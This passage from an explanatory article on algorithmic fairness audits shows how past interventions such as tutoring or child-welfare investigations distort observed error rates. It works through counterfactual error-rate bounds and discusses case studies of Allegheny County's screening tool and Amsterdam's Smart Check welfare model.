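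Observed error rates are good enough for auditing a model that allocates tutoring if tutoring was rare or had very little effect. But an agency can't easily claim that its own intervention does nothing. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, list fewer later referrals and fewer removals among the improvements they looked for. If screeners' decisions can reduce both, neither outcome is safe to treat as Y0, the outcome without intervention.

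### Tabulating past treatment

The auditor now counts how often each group received treatment at each level of the score. In the version of the tutoring district's records where teachers could not tell which pupils with the same flag were at risk, tutors reached 297 of M's 440 flagged pupils and 168 of its 560 unflagged ones, compared with 99 and 56 in L. This difference is enough to warn an auditor that comparing observed error rates could be misleading.

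The same counts also limit how large the distortion can be. Every tutored pupil passed, and any of them might have failed without a tutor. M's counterfactual true positive rate would be highest, at (104 + 297)/(104 + 297 + 56), or 88%, if all of its tutored flagged pupils would have failed without a tutor and all of its tutored unflagged pupils would have passed. In the opposite case it would be 104/(104 + 56 + 168), or 32%. The range for L is 66% to 83%. These ranges require no assumption about how teachers chose whom to tutor, but they are too wide to show which group the model serves better.

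In a district with little tutoring, the same calculation can show that the observed true positive rate is close enough to the counterfactual rate for an auditor to use. Suppose only ten pupils in a group had tutors, six of them flagged, and all ten passed. If 316 flagged and 78 unflagged pupils failed, the observed rate is 80.2%, and the counterfactual rate must be between 79.4% and 80.5%.

### Reporting both sets of rates

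If the worst-case range is wide, the auditor has to estimate the counterfactual rates. A report should show them next to the observed rates, along with how far they depend on assumptions. For the tutoring district it might contain this table, whose fourth column assumes that tutored pupils would have failed between 1 and 1.25 times as often as untutored pupils with the same flag:

| | Observed | Counterfactual, estimated | With some hidden differences | Worst case |
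|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate, M** | 65% | 80% | 79% to 82% | 32% to 88% |
| **True positive rate, L** | 77.5% | 80% | 80% to 81% | 66% to 83% |
| **False positive rate, M** | 40% | 20% | 12% to 20% | 7% to 50% |
| **False positive rate, L** | 28% | 20% | 18% to 20% | 16% to 31% |

The estimates are also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the estimated rates have margins of error of roughly five percentage points for M and four for L. M's margins are wider because fewer of its flagged pupils went without tutors. The gap between the groups' true positive rates has a margin of about six points, so the district could not rule out a gap of five points even though the estimates are equal.

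Readers who distrust the causal assumptions can see what the conclusion would be without them. If they saw only the third column, they might not realize that the equality depends on the assumption that teachers had no special knowledge of their pupils.

### What the four possible results mean

| | Counterfactual rates equal | Counterfactual rates unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed rates equal** | No evidence of unequal errors, if the intervals are narrow. Keep the model and repeat the audit when treatment changes. | Past treatment is hiding a real gap. Don't treat the observed result as a pass. Look for the cause. |
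| **Observed rates unequal** | Past treatment explains the gap. Leave the flags alone and examine how people got treatment. | The model makes more errors for one group. Look for the cause, and judge any correction against Y0. |

The tutoring district belongs in the lower left cell, so its observed gap is no reason to change the model. The district should instead ask why L received a third as much tutoring as M when it had as many at-risk pupils. If the district applies the correction against recorded outcomes, it moves to the upper right cell, where L's counterfactual true positive rate is 66% and M's is 80%. A second audit against recorded outcomes would not detect that difference.

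When observed and counterfactual error rates are both unequal, the two gaps can favor different groups. Suppose the model had flagged 85% of M's at-risk pupils and 80% of L's, and tutors had saved the same shares of flagged and unflagged at-risk pupils as in the original example. M's observed true positive rate would be 72%, below L's 77.5%, although the model is better at finding M's at-risk pupils. An auditor who knew only that a gap existed might try to help the wrong group.

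A gap in counterfactual error rates may come from sparse records or from how risk is distributed within each group, so the agency should check for those causes before it considers changing any flags.

### Why a passed audit can expire

If the district had first audited its model in the year before tutoring began, every recorded outcome would have been a Y0, so the model would have passed. After a year of tutoring, the same flags would have failed the audit because the district had helped more people in group M.

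Mishler and Dalmasso's argument that new ways of allocating treatment shift observed error rates rests on a short formula. Let W stand for everything about a person that affects both treatment and outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it. Let π be the probability that such a person gets treatment, and let μ0 and μ1 be the probabilities of Y = 1 without and with it. Then

P(Y = 1 given W) = (1 − π) × μ0 + π × μ1

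A new model is supposed to change π. If π changes more in one group than in the other, the groups' observed error rates can diverge.

One of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations shows that helping a group can make a model look worse for that group. Y = 1 is again a good outcome, owning a home, and the model predicts it from income alone. It predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, which is correct for 55% of them in both groups. Lenders then approve more of the low-income applicants in the group with lower average income, multiplying their odds of a loan by up to 10,000. At the top of that range, nearly all of them get one. The example's settings imply that the model's negative predictions are then right only 19% of the time in that group, and that its overall accuracy there falls from 78% to 64%, because more of the people it predicted wouldn't own homes now do.

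A change in treatment affects neither counterfactual error rates nor the share of each group that the model flags, which doesn't depend on outcomes. But this assumes that the population stays the same, and real populations change. A district has to estimate the counterfactual rates again when its pupils get a new exam or a new head teacher.

Allegheny County provides evidence that a model can change treatment unequally. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, nearly all of them concerning neglect, for which screeners may choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool narrowed that gap by an estimated 3.3 points, and by 6.0 points among the calls with the highest scores. Yearly estimates suggest that the overall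 gap then widened again. An auditor who compared error rates by race using later calls to the hotline as the outcome could therefore have found different results in different years without any change in the model's accuracy. (Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped to build the tool, as the paper discloses.)

A successful model can also make the next audit harder. Since late 2018, the county's software has recommended investigation by default when a call scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or younger, and supervisors must give written reasons for overriding it. The rule covers about a quarter of referrals, so an auditor may find few high-scoring calls that were not investigated. The overrides are valuable data, but supervisors presumably don't choose them at random.

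### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county has published more about its tool than most agencies do. The choice of outcome has been a problem from the start. The version that went into use in August 2016 contained two models. One predicted whether the child would be removed from home if the screener opened an investigation. The other predicted whether there would be another call about the child if the screener did not open one, which is a prediction of Y0.

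In 2018 the county dropped the second model, which predicted repeat calls. Although that outcome had the right baseline, it was a poor measure of danger. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that repeat calls often come from custody disputes, and that calls to the hotline are the most racially disproportionate step in the process. The repeat-call scores also added nothing to the removal scores in predicting hospital visits for injuries. These are good reasons for the county's decision, and they apply equally to the repeat calls that Coston and colleagues used.

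Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*, chose removal because it is a good proxy for severe maltreatment and because screeners, who might otherwise make the model's predictions come true, don't decide on removals. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the tool still influences removals, "creating a feedback loop", and partly for that reason declines to call the tool fair or unfair. Both points have some force. Investigators never see the score, but a removal usually follows an investigation, and the score affects who is investigated.

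Vaithianathan and colleagues trained and tested the second version on the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated. They compared accuracy by race using the AUROC, which was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. This comparison doesn't directly measure accuracy on the calls that screeners had turned away. Among investigated families, services may have prevented some removals, so a high score followed by no removal could be a false alarm or a case where services worked.

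To check that the scores reflected more than the agency's own behaviour, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared them with hospital records. The odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for non-Black children. Hospital records are useful here because they measure what happens to children, while removal measures what officials do. But an investigation can also prevent an injury, so the records still include the effect of treatment. If investigations protected more high-risk Black children, that alone would have weakened the link between score and injury for them, and we can't tell from this comparison whether that happened or the model predicts less well for them. A check using cancer, which abuse doesn't cause, was also less conclusive than it might have been, because among non-Black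 children the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined the screeners' decisions instead of the model's flags. They count a missed case when a screener turned a call away and a child was removed within six months. They count an unnecessary investigation in two ways. These are shares of all referrals, so they are not error rates in the sense of equalized odds:

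| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turned away, then a removal** | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| **Investigated, no removal** | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| **Investigated, no allegation substantiated** | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three shares fell in both groups, which is good evidence that screening improved. The missed cases involve families whom nobody investigated after the call, so their outcomes match the baseline. The second row has the familiar flaw of counting a family as a mistake if an investigation brought help that made removal unnecessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues point this out and add the third measure, substantiation, partly for that reason. Helping a family during an investigation can't change whether the original allegation was true, though an investigator still has to judge that correctly. The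 choice of measure matters most for the highest-scoring calls, where unnecessary investigations became more common by the removal measure but less common by the substantiation measure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it labelled each application as worthy or not worthy of investigation. The city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

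The outcome was a caseworker's judgement that an application deserved investigation. Investigating an application doesn't change whether it was correct on the day it arrived, so investigation averts no cases, and observed error rates don't have the problem they had in the tutoring district. They had other problems, though. The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled worthy of investigation, while the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of recipients.

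The city wanted equal "false positive shares", meaning that the same percentage of each whole group should be wrongly flagged. Its original model looked quite different depending on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

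The first two rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests the reverse. The city reweighted its training data by nationality, and in tests on past applications this removed most of the gap it cared about. It then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was not much better than caseworkers at finding problems. The city shelved it in November 2023.

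Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. Past treatment is an unlikely explanation, given the kind of outcome involved. A fairness result can evidently stop holding for other reasons, such as a change in who applies or in how caseworkers judge applicants, and using counterfactual error rates would not have protected the city from such changes.

The evaluations used these outcomes:

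| Evaluation | Outcome | Could earlier decisions have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaithianathan and colleagues, accuracy by race** | Removal within two years of an investigation | Yes, through services. Missing for calls turned away. |
| **Vaithianathan and colleagues, hospital check** | Injury visits | Yes, if an investigation or removal protected the child |
| **Rittenhouse and colleagues, missed cases** | Removal within six months of a call turned away | Not by investigating that call |
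| **Rittenhouse and colleagues, unnecessary investigations** | No removal, or no substantiated allegation | Yes for removal, no for substantiation |
| **Amsterdam's tests of Smart Check** | Caseworkers' judgement of the application | No, but the judgement could be wrong |

### Software, audit methods and the law

Standard fairness tools make it easiest to compare observed error rates. Fairlearn's function for measuring the equalized-odds gap takes predictions, group membership and an argument named "y_true". AIF360's post-processing method takes one dataset with true labels and one with predicted labels. Neither has an input for who received treatment. A user with a single column of recorded outcomes will naturally supply that column, and the software cannot detect that some of the "true" labels reflect successful treatment.

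As a workaround, an auditor can estimate counterfactual error rates with Fairlearn's function, which accepts a weight for each person, by supplying only the untreated people and weighting each by the inverse of their estimated probability of going untreated. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, this method offers no protection if the model of that probability is wrong.

Newer audit methods can rely on the same assumption. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for outside auditors who can query a model only a limited number of times. The auditor checks cases one at a time and stops once the evidence shows whether the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance. To compare true positive rates, the method draws cases only from people with Y = 1 and treats that label as the ground truth. In the tutoring district, the pool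 would include M's 160 failing pupils but none of the 240 whom tutors kept from failing. More queries would make the auditor more confident in a rate of 65% that leaves out those 240 pupils.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, avoid group error rates. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, someone who challenges a hiring model may have to prove that a less discriminatory model could have performed about as well. Their method estimates the best available trade-off between discrimination and performance by training as few as seven small models. It measures discrimination by how often each group is selected, which past treatment can't distort. However, it measures performance by how well a model predicts recorded labels, so for an allocation model, past treatment would still distort the performance measure.

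As of late 2026, the main rules on algorithmic audits don't specify which outcome to use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, as Cen and colleagues note, but the city's rules require only selection or scoring rates by sex and race, which are calculated without outcomes and so aren't error rates. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are and, where appropriate, how they perform for particular groups, but lets providers choose the metric. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required organizations that use high-risk systems to describe their performance metrics in an impact assessment, also without prescribing error rates. An agency that reports error rates under rules like these can therefore use recorded outcomes without explaining whether its own decisions changed them.
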